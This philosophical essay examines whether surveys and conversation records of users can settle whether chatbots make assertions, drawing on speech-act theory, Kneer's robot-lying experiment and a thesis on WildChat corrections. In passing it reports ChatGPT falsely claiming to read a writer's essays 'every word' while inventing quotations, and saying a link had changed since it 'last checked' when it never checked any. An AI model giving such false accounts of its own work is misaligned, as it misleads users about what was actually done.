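# Can Surveys of Users Settle Whether Chatbots Make Assertions?

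## What is being asked when we ask whether a chatbot asserts?

Assertion is the speech act of putting a proposition forward as true. People assert whenever they state, claim or affirm something, and this is arguably the central use of sentences. A chatbot is a computer program that answers its users in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of writing and then produce text a small piece at a time. Much of that text looks like assertion, but philosophers disagree about whether any of it is.

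Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, call the affirmative answer the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, which holds that chatbots are the kinds of things that can assert and that at least some of what current ones produce is assertion. They accept only the weaker view that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some of the features of a full asserter, or have them only in part, much as toddlers do.

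Suppose most users take a chatbot's sentences as claims. Whether this settles that chatbots make assertions depends on what asserting is and on exactly what researchers asked the users.

### One sentence from four sources

A clerk at a museum's ticket desk tells a visitor, "The museum closes at six." An actor playing a clerk reads the same sentence out on stage. A parrot in the museum shop squawks the sentence, which it learned from the staff. A chatbot writes it when a user asks about opening hours.

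A clerk who says that the museum closes at six asserts that it does. An actor who says the same sentence on stage does not, so the audience has no grounds for complaint if the real museum nearby closes at five. A parrot that repeats the sentence doesn't assert it either, because it isn't vouching for anything. People disagree about whether a chatbot that produces the sentence asserts it.

All four produce the same words, so the words alone cannot make the difference. The German logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from its assertoric force, which makes an utterance an assertion rather than a question, a guess, a quotation or a line in a play. For example, a visitor who says "If the museum closes at six, we have an hour left" uses the clerk's words with the clerk's meaning, but she asserts only the whole conditional. She does not assert that the museum closes at six,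 and may have no idea when it closes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* recounts that the American philosopher C. S. Peirce made the same distinction. He held that a person can affirm a proposition, doubt it, wish it true or ask about it without changing the proposition itself.

We can grant that a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary meaning and still not know whether the chatbot asserted anything. Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend this position in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that a word carries its conventional meaning even when nobody intended that word. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has uttered a false sentence rather than a meaningless one, and would lose points for it in a trivia contest. Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar" and think a chatbot can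 clear it without having intentions or a mind. Other researchers, including the linguist Emily Bender, deny that chatbot output has meaning and hold that readers project meaning onto it. Anyone who agrees with Bender will find it hard even to raise the question about assertion. Stone and Stojnić say themselves that their conclusion leaves that question open.

Williams and Bayne give two cases in which a sentence is produced but not asserted. A person can say "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She understands the sentence, and it is true, but she has not asserted it. On the view Williams and Bayne describe, ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not even be saying anything. An account of assertion has to explain what the clerk has that the microphone tester lacks.

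### Belief, truth and usefulness

Three other things are easy to confuse with assertion, and each could mislead someone designing a survey.

An assertion need not convince anybody. The British philosopher J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, distinguished uttering meaningful words from the act a speaker performs in uttering them, such as stating, asking or warning, which he called the illocutionary act. He called bringing about further effects, such as convincing or frightening someone, the perlocutionary act. A clerk who tells a suspicious visitor the closing time has asserted it even if the visitor walks off to check the sign. A listener can also come to believe something the speaker did not assert. A tourist in the theatre might go home convinced by the actor's line that the museum closes at six.

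Assertion does not require truth either. If winter hours began yesterday and the clerk didn't notice, she has still made an assertion, but a false one. The parrot's words may be true even though it asserts nothing.

Of the three, usefulness is the easiest to mistake for assertion with chatbots. In 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein described asking GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for a camp that could take his children on two odd days. It gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. Stone and Stojnić use the story to show that users treat a chatbot's words as referring to things in the world and as capable of being true. The story is good evidence for that, but it is not yet evidence that Klein took GPT-5 to be asserting anything, because people rely on instruments in much the same way. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in a passage that Williams and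 Bayne quote, imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. The device is useful and responds to correction, but Butlin and Viebahn find it implausible that it asserts the temperature.

The definition at the head of this section does not decide such cases by itself. In a weak sense, an out-of-date label on a bottle puts something forward as true, and so does a guess. The stronger sense, which fits the clerk, seems to be "puts forward as true with assertoric force", but force is what needed explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this complaint about the closely related phrase "presents as true". The definition is good enough to identify the topic, but deciding whether a chatbot asserts requires an account of what asserting consists in.

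### Three families of account

In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili traces much of the academic dispute about chatbots to a disagreement about what asserting requires. Proposals about what turns a sentence into an assertion fall into three families.

Uptake is the hearer's recognition of an utterance as the speech act it is meant to be. On an uptake account, this recognition helps make an utterance an assertion. The idea comes from Austin, who held that a speaker has not warned someone unless the listener hears what was said and takes it in a certain way. In the museum example, the clerk's sentence is a statement partly because the visitor takes it as one.

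A practice account explains assertion in terms of conventions, norms or socially recognised commitments. Michael Dummett held that speakers conventionally use declarative sentences to assert and interrogatives to ask. Timothy Williamson identifies assertion by a single rule, that one must assert something only if one knows it. A speaker who breaks the rule still asserts, as a player who commits a foul is still playing. On Robert Brandom's account, the clerk commits herself to defending her claim against legitimate challenges and licenses the visitor to repeat whatever follows from it. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) also treats assertion as a norm-governed social practice, and sets two requirements for taking part: an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

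On a speaker-state account, an assertion requires certain beliefs, intentions or other states in the speaker. The best-known version adapts Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of meaning. The clerk asserts that the museum closes at six if and only if there is some hearer for whom she has three intentions:

- that her utterance produce in the hearer the belief that the museum closes at six;
- that the hearer recognise this intention;
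- that the hearer form the belief at least partly because of having recognised it.

Whether the clerk meets that definition depends on the clerk's intentions about the visitor, not on how the visitor actually responds. The definition is therefore not an uptake account, even though every line of it mentions hearers.

Theories of assertion often draw on more than one family, so the labels classify the elements of a theory better than they classify philosophers. John Searle, for instance, holds both that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise what the speaker is doing and that, under a rule, the utterance counts as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says. Marsili declines to pick a single characterisation, and argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees.

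### What researchers can ask users

Construal data are evidence of how ordinary people interpret an utterance. They may come from surveys, experiments or records of conversation, and researchers may collect them to answer any of three different questions.

One question is what people call the output. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" in reply to a query has said something. A researcher could ask a thousand users the same question, and whether they would report that the chatbot "said", "stated", "claimed" or "guessed" it. Professional usage is also evidence. Engineers say a model is "hallucinating" when it outputs falsehoods presented as facts, and Williams and Bayne point out that this presupposes that some outputs present things as facts and others do not. For example, nobody worries much about false sentences in a short story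 that the user requested.

The verbs people use for chatbots are unreliable evidence, though. Klein wrote that GPT-5 "found" him the camps, but people also write that a blood test "found" something. Stone and Stojnić cite this parallel as a reason not to read much agency into his wording. "Said" may be no better, since people also write that a clock "says" it is half past five.

A different question is how people respond to what a chatbot says. They may believe the sentence, repeat it to a friend, or turn up at the museum at half past five. They may also ask how the chatbot knows, or complain when the doors are shut. Records of conversations are useful because they show people reacting without a questionnaire in front of them. In June 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published her exchange with ChatGPT about which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When the system offered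 to pick out the strongest pieces, she asked how it would know. Later she grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading them. It replied that it was reading "every word" and gave quotations, which she rejected because she had never written those lines. People ordinarily challenge an assertion as she did, by asking about its grounds and then calling it false. Her screenshots don't show whether she would have used the word "assertion".

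Researchers can also ask people whether they think the system believes things, intends things or is conscious. In a survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more often tended to attribute more (cited in Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). This result shows what people believe about the system. To draw a conclusion about assertion from it, we need a further premise about which inner states asserting requires, and consciousness may not be one of them.

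The answers to the three questions can vary independently. A user might rely on a chatbot for every museum visit while being certain that it has no mind. Another might readily say that it "claims" things but never act on what it says. A headline that most users "treat chatbots as asserting" could be based on answers to any of the three questions, so readers need to know which.

### Money and mushrooms

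Even if a survey asked clear questions, we would still have to decide how its results bear on whether the chatbot asserted anything. Two comparisons illustrate the possible answers.

A banknote is a piece of printed paper that works as money partly because people accept it in exchange for goods, expecting that others will accept it from them. If everybody stopped accepting it for good, it would no longer be money. Laws and central banks also play a part, and a child who sells a sweet for a Monopoly dollar has not created a currency. But an investigator who records that shopkeepers across a country accept a certain note has recorded part of what makes it money.

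Mushrooms are different, because people's beliefs about a mushroom do not make it edible. Death caps are poisonous even if nine villagers in ten believe they are good to eat. The villagers' opinions can still be useful evidence. If they have picked a species for generations, they are probably right about it, and a visitor with no laboratory would do well to ask them. But whether the species is edible does not depend on their testimony, which can mislead, especially where a poisonous species looks like a harmless one.

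Construal data bear constitutively on assertion when the responses they record help make the utterance an assertion, as people's acceptance of a banknote helps make it money. They bear evidentially when the responses are only a sign, perhaps a misleading one, of whether the utterance is an assertion. The two cases differ most clearly in how much room they leave for error. A whole village can be wrong about whether a mushroom is edible, but it is much harder to see how a whole country could be wrong in taking its own banknotes for money.

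Even in the money case, what matters is whether people accept the note in practice, not what they say in a questionnaire. Shopkeepers who tell an interviewer that they would refuse a note, but take it every day, have misreported a practice that goes on regardless. Likewise, if users' responses did help to make a chatbot's output an assertion, the relevant responses would presumably be those in the conversation, such as Guinzburg's challenges. A later survey would be a more or less reliable way of finding out about them. Users' opinions about how the machine works inside seem much more like opinions about the mushroom.

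Assertion seems more like money on an uptake account and more like mushrooms on a speaker-state account. A practice account is harder to place, because a practice depends on what people in general do, but any one person can still misread a move within it.

Whether chatbots make assertions affects how we describe some familiar failures. On the usual definition, a lie is an insincere assertion, so a system that cannot assert cannot lie in that sense. According to Stone and Stojnić, ChatGPT was not retrieving Guinzburg's essays to analyze them in any way when it produced the sentence about reading every word. The sentence was false and misled her for a while. To call it a lie, we first need to know whether it was an assertion, and whether her taking it as one is relevant to that.

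## What have studies of users found?

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that asked people directly whether a chatbot had asserted something, claimed it, or merely generated a sentence, though one may exist. Most of the evidence is about whether people think a machine can lie, how much they trust it, and whom they blame when it goes wrong.

Lying is the closest of these topics to assertion, because on the usual definition only something that can make assertions can lie. The most relevant experiment on lying dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and its participants judged a fictional robot.

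### A robot at the hotel desk

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people judge a lying robot as they judge a lying person. In this vignette study, participants read a short story about a hotel receptionist named Ken and answered questions about it. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot, driven by artificial intelligence, that could make its own decisions. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want visitors. One Monday, a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office but says she is not in the hotel.

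Kneer also varied whether this answer was true. In one version, Mary is in her office. In the other, she has just gone out on errands without Ken knowing, so his answer is true by accident. Each participant read one of the four resulting stories, then said whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, and whether he did deceive him or her. They also rated how much blame Ken deserved from one to seven.

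Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The analysis excluded people who failed an attention check, got wrong whether Ken's statement was true, rushed through the main task or were not native English speakers, which left 333. Kneer had registered these criteria in advance, which made it harder to choose exclusions that favoured a particular result.

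| Speaker | Ken's statement | Said Ken lied | Said Ken intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | False | 92% (90 of 98) | 83% (81 of 98) |
| Robot | False | 92% (85 of 92) | 85% (78 of 92) |
| Human | True by accident | 75% (52 of 69) | 97% (67 of 69) |
| Robot | True by accident | 64% (47 of 74) | 78% (58 of 74) |

Kneer gives the percentages for lying. The counts, and the percentages for intention, follow from the coefficients in the paper's regression tables.

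In all four versions, a majority said that Ken lied. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement happened to be true. When Mary really was out, fewer than 20% thought that Ken had deceived the guest, but most called the answer a lie. The guest had received correct information, so those participants must have been relying on what they thought was going on in Ken's mind.

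### How much of a difference could the study have missed?

Kneer concludes that in this context the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to humans. That is a reasonable summary of the results for the false statement, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the true difference could still be about eight percentage points in either direction.

It is too strong for the accidentally true statement. The gap between 75% and 64% has a p-value of .125. If people in general judged the two speakers alike, samples of this size would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The gap is therefore not statistically significant by the usual convention. But failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and a confidence interval makes this easier to see.

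Suppose that the 143 people who read the accidentally true version split evenly, with 71.5 in each group. The margin of error on the gap is then

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 71.5 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 71.5) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The observed gap is 11 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 26 points. With the actual group sizes of 69 and 74 it runs from about −3 to 27. The results are compatible with people being slightly readier to call the robot a liar. They are also compatible with people being readier to call the human one by a quarter of the whole sample. To shrink the margin to five points, an experimenter would need roughly 640 people in each group, about nine times as many.

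This undermines the claim that participants judged robots and humans alike, but not the finding that most of them were willing to say that a robot lied.

The answers about intention do differ clearly when the statement was accidentally true. In that version, 97% said that the human intended to deceive the guest and 78% said so of the robot, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance (p < .001). Kneer thinks this probably explains why somewhat fewer people called the robot a liar in that version. The gap may not mean that people hesitate to credit robots with intentions, because the table shows a slightly higher figure for the robot than for the human when the statement was false. Most of the gap in the accidentally true version comes from a rise in the human's figure, from 83% to 97%, although the human, Ken, believes the same thing and says the same words in both stories. It isn't obvious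 why Mary's errands should make his intention clearer.

### The robot that "thinks"

Participants read that the robot "thinks" Mary is in her office, but whether a real chatbot thinks anything is one of the main points in dispute. The result therefore shows only that most people will call it a lie when a machine makes its own decisions, believes the manager is in and says she is out. They might not say the same if they had to judge for themselves what the machine believed.

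It made sense to write the story this way, because a fair comparison between a lying human and a lying robot has to hold everything else fixed, including what the speaker believes. Problems arise only when we use the result for a different purpose.

The story never states that Ken intends to deceive the guest, yet about four in five of the participants who read about the robot said that the robot did. They could have answered that a robot cannot intend anything. But they had already read that the robot "thinks she is in" and "says she is out", and inferring an intention to deceive from that is easier than deciding whether a robot can think or say something in the first place.

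Kneer grants that such robots may lack intentions on philosophers' more demanding accounts, but argues that this matters little in practice because people's everyday psychology determines how they judge and interact with robots. That seems right for predicting whom hotel guests will blame, but whether a robot has intentions matters a great deal on a speaker-state account of assertion, because a robot does not gain an intention when people credit it with one.

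Participants may also call a statement a lie without treating it as an assertion. Kneer starts from three features that Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed in 1981 as typical of lies: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The list does not include assertoric force as a separate requirement. A participant could therefore have answered "yes, Ken lied" because they noticed the disbelief and the deceit, without having any view on whether a robot can make assertions. Some philosophers define lying in terms of assertion, and under their definition this answer implies that Ken asserted something, but the participant did not report that view.

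People also do not attribute mental states to machines in every case. In another study, which Kneer ran with Mikalonytė, participants were unwilling to say that an AI had wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one, even when they counted the result as art. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that participants who watched a short video presenting language models as companions credited the models more fully with capacities such as having intentions and remembering things than other participants did. A follow-up with 604 people gave the same result. If a version of the hotel story left readers to decide what the robot believed, their answers might depend partly on what they had recently watched.

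### The same words from a person and from an AI

Other researchers have kept the words the same and varied only who had supposedly produced them. Rao and Wu (2025) did this with irony in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour is being ironic only if she knows that it is raining and doesn't mean what she says. Rao and Wu showed participants similarly out-of-place remarks and attributed them either to a human or to an AI companion. Participants took the remarks as ironic significantly less often when they were attributed to the AI. Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed weaker responses to the AI's irony, both when the brain begins to process meaning and later, when it reanalyses a remark that doesn't fit. Rao and Wu conclude that people only partly adopt an "intentional stance" towards AI, which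 means explaining its behaviour by ascribing mental states to it.

People in the experiment looked less often for a hidden point in an AI's words, but this doesn't show that they were less inclined to hear those words as assertions. Irony involves saying something without meaning it. A listener who doesn't suspect irony in "Lovely weather" may take it as a mistaken report about the weather, which would be an assertion, or as a glitch, which would not. The experiment didn't establish which of these two interpretations people chose.

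*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with an ambiguous message. Listeners who thought the message came from ChatGPT did less to work out what the sender must have meant than listeners who thought it came from an adult. They still rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate in this way highly. The paper summarizes their view of ChatGPT as "capable, but not cooperative".

These results conflict slightly with the near-identical judgments of the two receptionists. That may be because readers of the hotel story were told what the robot had in mind and did not have to work it out. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. "The museum closes at six" also needs far less interpretation than an ironic remark, so the source may make less difference to how people take it. Still, we can't assume that people take a sentence from a machine as they would take it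 from a museum clerk.

### Gate 42

Kneer now leads a project that comes closer to the question of assertion, Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI), with researchers in Graz, Kraków, Bucharest and Zurich. ERA-LEARN's *Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction*, an entry in a European listing of research projects, gives its dates as March 2025 to February 2028. The team wants to find out what people in different languages and cultures expect of conversational AI, and how they react when it breaks those expectations. The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* adds that the researchers will track whether the answers change with the stakes, the system's complexity and how far people project a mind onto it.

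In June 2025 the project held a two-day conference in Graz called "AI Assertion". The first question in the announcement was whether large language models can make assertions. Others were whether people expect the same of an AI speaker as of a human one, and whether lying and bullshitting require "a full-fledged human agent". The organisers invited philosophers, linguists, cognitive scientists and people who study how humans use computers.

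A news page from the University of Graz describes a preliminary study in which more than 3,000 participants imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris and hearing "Gate 42". In some versions, the person at the counter guessed, either correctly or incorrectly. In another, the person knew the gate. In the most relevant version, the person said 42 because the flight normally leaves from there, which is a good reason but not a guarantee.

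Most participants disliked the guesses, even the one that turned out to be correct. They counted the well-grounded answer as successful communication even if it turned out to be wrong. But when a chatbot gave the answers, they counted only correct and truthful information as successful. The University of Graz reports this pattern without percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

The result could support two views of how people understand a chatbot's sentences. On one view, participants thought the chatbot was making a claim and held it to a stricter standard than they would a person. On the other, they treated it like a departures board. A board that shows the wrong gate has failed, and we don't excuse it even if the flight usually leaves from that gate. We excuse people for honest mistakes because we care about their reasons, and participants may not have thought that a chatbot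 had any. Asking whether communication succeeded cannot distinguish these views, because both a claim and a reading on a display can succeed or fail.

Answers about the lucky guess might help. A traveller who reads the right time off a stopped clock still gets what she needed, whereas people criticise a clerk who was only guessing, even when the guess is right. If participants objected to a chatbot's correct answer because it had no good basis, that would look more like criticism of a speaker. It would not settle the question, because a traveller can complain that a clock is unreliable without thinking that it asserts anything.

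HERA's *NIHAI*, a page from a European network of humanities funders, lists four papers from the project so far. They cover moral judgment, trust and responsibility, harms from chatbots, and what people count as fake news. In one, participants were more likely to say that an AI system should choose a fair option even when another option would produce more overall benefit. Studies comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and humans are still in preparation.

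Research outside the project has a similar emphasis. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* reports a survey of 220 people and interviews with 12 about deceptive output from ChatGPT. The most common kinds they had encountered were over-simplifications and outdated information. But it was the researchers who classed false, inaccurate or misleading output as "banal" deception, so that label does not show that users thought ChatGPT was trying to deceive them, or even that it had told them anything.

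*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, includes people's comments on who controls what a chatbot does. About 31% pointed to the humans behind it. They might think that the chatbot makes claims for which its developers are responsible, as an employer can be responsible for what a clerk tells visitors, but they might equally think that the developers make the claims, or that nobody does. Some comments described AI as programmed code that cannot act and "can only inform". The word "inform" doesn't show whether these people thought AI makes assertions, because it applies to a timetable as well as to a clerk.

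### Users who argue with chatbots

Amanda Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT about her essays without any researcher asking her to. For a master's thesis in linguistics, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat for other users who did something similar. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them between April 2023 and April 2024 by offering free access to the models to people who agreed to share what they wrote.

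Erdal first narrowed the collection to 97,729 English conversations with at least six turns, no code blocks and little toxic content. Erdal then found four suitable cases by searching for words such as "no", "actually" and "wrong" near the start of a user's message, and a fifth by browsing. The chatbot's replies in these conversations tended to begin with an apology, so Erdal searched for two such apologies in a row, checked the 161 matches by hand and found 19 more cases. In all 24 conversations, a user pursued an error over several turns. The thesis analyses six of these conversations closely.

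Erdal singles out four things that users did. They contradicted the chatbot from their own knowledge, which conversation analysts call counterinforming. They tested it with questions they already knew the answer to. For example, one user asked for the words of a hymn that the chatbot had repeatedly misidentified. They also asked it to account for its mistakes, often suggesting an explanation themselves, and they complained to it.

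One user asked ChatGPT to describe the asteroid Perdix and got a long answer that began with the wrong catalogue number. "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" the user wrote. ChatGPT apologised and agreed but didn't explain the mistake, so the user asked why it had said 11195 and whether it had hallucinated. It replied that this was an error in the information provided and not a hallucination. The user politely disagreed ("i think you may have hallucinated"), pointed out that AI systems are known for it, and asked where the wrong information had come from. ChatGPT gave a general account of training data, and the user then repeated the original request with the correct number in it.

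Another user asked for the page with drivers for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT gave three links, none of which worked. The user reported the first failure gently, quoting the error message and adding "I think that link is wrong". After the second, the user suggested trying Acer's Japanese site. After the third, the user complained, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister", and the thesis takes its title from this complaint. ChatGPT apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked any link. The user did not challenge this and moved on to other subjects.

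Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for a chatbot that users like these treat as an imperfect tool but also hold to account as they would a person. In the laptop complaint, the user does both in one sentence, with "robot" for something a person has and uses and "mister" for someone she can reproach. People swear at printers without expecting an answer, but a chatbot always replies, usually with an apology or an explanation.

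The asteroid user's replies look more like responses to an assertion than the laptop user's do. The asteroid user disputed the number and asked for its source, much as Guinzburg challenged what ChatGPT told her. The laptop user was mostly objecting to a service that didn't work. "It is wrong again" could refer equally well to the link or to what ChatGPT had said about it.

Even an explicit correction can be ambiguous. A different user wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case and wrote "that is incorrect" when ChatGPT got the facts wrong. The user made two more corrections, the last containing about 175 words copied from an authoritative source, and wrote "thanks" once the paragraph was good enough. The user never asked why the mistakes had happened, and Erdal interprets the corrections largely as ways of getting a better paragraph out of a tool. Typing "that is incorrect" to a chatbot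 may dispute what it said, as it would with a person, or may just be the quickest way to supply better input.

Erdal argues that the chatbot's replies mirror the user's attitude. When users marked something as an error, the chatbot apologized and admitted the mistake, but when the court-case user merely asked for a new version without the faulty detail, it did not apologize. A long exchange about who was at fault may therefore result partly from how the system answers, so it is not independent evidence of what the user believed at the start. Erdal also could not ask the users what they thought they were doing.

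These conversations show that some people challenge chatbots as though they had made claims, but not how common this is. The 24 conversations are about one in 4,000 of the 97,729. That is not the rate at which users challenge false statements, because the searches caught only certain wordings and the selection required a user to pursue the problem more than once. Users who never noticed an error, or who noticed one and left, would not be among the 24. The selection therefore favours users who argue, and people who treat a chatbot purely as a tool are probably the most likely to give up without complaining. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old, and Erdal expects systems with web access to produce fewer broken links. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample conversations at random, check the chatbot's statements for errors, and count how many of the users who noticed an error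 disputed it, worked around it or left.

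## If hearers help to make an assertion, do users decide?

When a user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid, the objection may have been only a sign that ChatGPT had asserted something. On an uptake account, the user's response could also have helped to make ChatGPT's sentence an assertion, because an assertion depends partly on the hearer taking it as a claim. Users would then help to decide whether chatbots make assertions. How much they decide depends on whether the hearer's recognition is only required for an assertion or can be enough by itself to turn a sentence into one.

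### What Austin required of the hearer

McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, quotes Austin's requirement that "the performance of an illocutionary act involves the securing of uptake". Austin thought this generally means getting the audience to understand both the meaning and the force of the words.

Austin therefore treats uptake as necessary, at least "generally", but not as sufficient. In the same passage he denies that performing the act is the same as achieving an effect on the audience, and elsewhere he requires the right person to carry out an accepted procedure in the right circumstances. A visitor who hears the parrot in the museum shop say "The museum closes at six", but can't see it, might take this for an answer from the staff, but nothing in Austin implies that the parrot has therefore stated anything.

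His example was warning, and the requirement suits some speech acts better than others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. Bill has not told Lisa this, but he still seems to have asserted it. Asserting, unlike telling, may not need a hearer. If so, a user's uptake could determine whether a chatbot has told her the closing time without determining whether the chatbot has asserted it.

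### Strawson's unread will

Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, doubts that a speech act always requires uptake, meaning that a hearer understands it. A man can leave someone money in a will that nobody ever reads. Strawson adds that the speaker need not even aim at uptake, because someone could make a gift in due form without expecting anybody to find out. He credits these objections to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and concludes only that the aim of securing uptake is a standard element of such acts, "if not an invariable" one. On this view, actual uptake is neither necessary nor sufficient for the act.

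His explanation of what a hearer recognises matters more for chatbots. Drawing on Grice, Strawson holds that understanding the force of an utterance involves recognising an intention that the speaker has towards the audience and wants them to recognise. "The ice over there is very thin" is a warning to a skater because the speaker intends to put her on her guard and wants her to recognise that intention. The remark needs no convention beyond the meanings of its words to be a warning.

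On this view, uptake is like recognising a friend, which a person cannot do if they are looking at a stranger, however sure they feel. If a chatbot has no intentions, a user who takes its sentence as a claim has misread it, and no uptake has occurred. Even if every user in a survey reported hearing a claim, the survey would only show how common the misreading is.

Strawson does allow that a speaker whose job is to give out information may be openly indifferent to whether anyone accepts it, and may be merely the "mouthpiece" of another agency, which has the relevant intentions in a general form. A clerk who recites opening hours all day may be such a speaker. So may a chatbot on a museum's website, since the museum wants visitors to learn the hours, though the assertion would then seem to be the museum's. OpenAI may likewise want ChatGPT to inform people in general, but presumably nobody there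 had any view about the asteroid Perdix. It is unclear whether such a general intention is enough for an assertion.

### A refusal that fails

Much of the later debate concerns sexual refusal. In a 1998 case from Jennifer Hornsby and Rae Langton, quoted in *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake* (Fisher, Francis and Townsend 2023), a woman says "No" to a man, intending to refuse sex, but he doesn't recognise that she is trying to refuse. Hornsby and Langton conclude that she "fails to perform the illocutionary act of refusal". They use such cases to argue that pornography can silence women by creating conditions in which a woman can say the words but cannot perform the act she intends. McDonald agrees that the woman fails to refuse, but adds that failing to refuse is not consenting, so the man wrongs her if he continues.

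On this view, refusal requires the right words and the woman's intention as well as uptake, so a man who heard a refusal where she meant none would not make her refuse. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, mentions that such silence can also be described as the lack of a "speech-act power". A power, an idea that comes from Hart, is roughly an ability that rules confer, such as the legal ability to make a will. If this applied to chatbots, a chatbot would need rules that empower it to assert as well as users who take it to be asserting.

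Grünberg (2011), in *Saying and Doing*, requires less. The speaker must perform the action of uttering meaningful words, and the hearer must understand them, including their force. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Grünberg treats speaking as an action, like raising one's arm, and whether a chatbot acts in that sense is as contentious as whether it asserts. So even if Stone and Stojnić are right that chatbots produce meaningful language, a chatbot whose user understands it may not meet both conditions.

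### Orders that turn into requests

Other philosophers give hearers more power. In *Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice*, Kukla (2014) argues that uptake can give an utterance a different force from the one the speaker was entitled to give it. In Kukla's example, Celia manages a factory floor and has the authority to give orders. Her workers are not used to taking orders from a woman there, so they hear what she says as requests and feel free to refuse. Kukla concludes that Celia has in fact made requests, whatever she intended. On this view, the speaker's intention contributes to the force of an utterance but has no privileged role.

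In this example, uptake settles which act Celia performed, but that does not show that uptake can create a speech act where there was none. The workers turned one human act into a closely related one, whereas users might have to turn text that nobody meant into an act. The text does, however, already have the usual form of an assertion. Hearing "The museum closes at six" as a claim is less strange than hearing "Hello" as a declaration of war, which is McDonald's example of where an unrestricted version of the theory could lead.

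McDonald rejects even restricted versions. She predicts that if somebody explained to the workers what Celia had intended, they would say that Celia had tried to give an order and that they had misunderstood, rather than insist that she had made a request. McDonald also argues that speech acts exercise normative powers, such as the power to bind oneself by a promise, and that nobody can exercise such a power unintentionally. If she is right, a chatbot without intentions could not perform any speech act, however its users responded. Strawson's bridge player is a possible counterexample, since a player who lets slip "redouble" in a strict game may have redoubled. McDonald limits her argument to ordinary conversation, where such strict rules rarely apply.

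Sbisà (2014), in *The Austinian Conception of Illocution and its Implications for Value Judgments*, is more cautious than Kukla. She describes uptake as an agreement, often unspoken, between the participants about what has been done. A speech act takes effect by changing what they may or must do. Someone who delivers a judgment, for example, becomes committed to its correctness, and the listener gains a licence to act on it. The agreement holds by default but can fail later, as when a couple turn out not to be married because one of them already had a spouse.

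Sbisà suggests that when the force of an utterance is unclear, a plausible interpretation that nobody contests can determine which act was performed. A patently wrong interpretation doesn't have this effect, because the other participants don't share it. Agreement is therefore essential to the act, though it doesn't make just anything an assertion. Sbisà leaves open whether speakers must actually obtain agreement or only do what would reasonably lead to it.

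Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the museum closes, asks "Are you sure?", gets the same answer and plans her afternoon around it. Nobody has contested her interpretation of the answer as an assertion. But the agreement Sbisà describes is between participants. To count the chatbot as a participant, we have to assume that it can take on commitments, and a practice account would have to explain that ability.

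### Invitations, guard dogs and jelly beans

Daniel Jacobson and Alexander Bird deny that speech acts need uptake at all, and argue mostly from examples. Wyatt's *Naming and Refusing* (2013) retells Jacobson's example, in which Sally posts Bill an invitation to her wedding. Because of a mental illness, Bill thinks she is showing it to him as a taunt, but she still seems to have invited him. In one of Bird's examples, a burglar sees a sign warning of fierce dogs, decides that it is a bluff and gets bitten. It would be hard for him to claim that he had not been warned.

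The burglar is a poor counterexample because he understood the sign as a warning and only doubted its sincerity, which counts as uptake in Austin's sense. Wyatt finds the same fault in Jacobson's original story, in which Bill merely thinks that Sally doesn't want him to come, and changes the story for that reason.

Bird's other example is harder to dismiss. Dorothy writes a will leaving £1,000,000 to a cats' home, and nobody finds it until long after her death. Bird thinks that she left the money when she wrote the will. Grünberg replies by imagining that Dorothy's son finds the paper first and thinks it is left over from his children's game of lawyers. Dorothy would then have told nobody what she wanted. That seems right about telling, but leaving money in a will may be different. Wyatt is inclined to say that the cats' home was entitled to the money even if nobody ever read the will.

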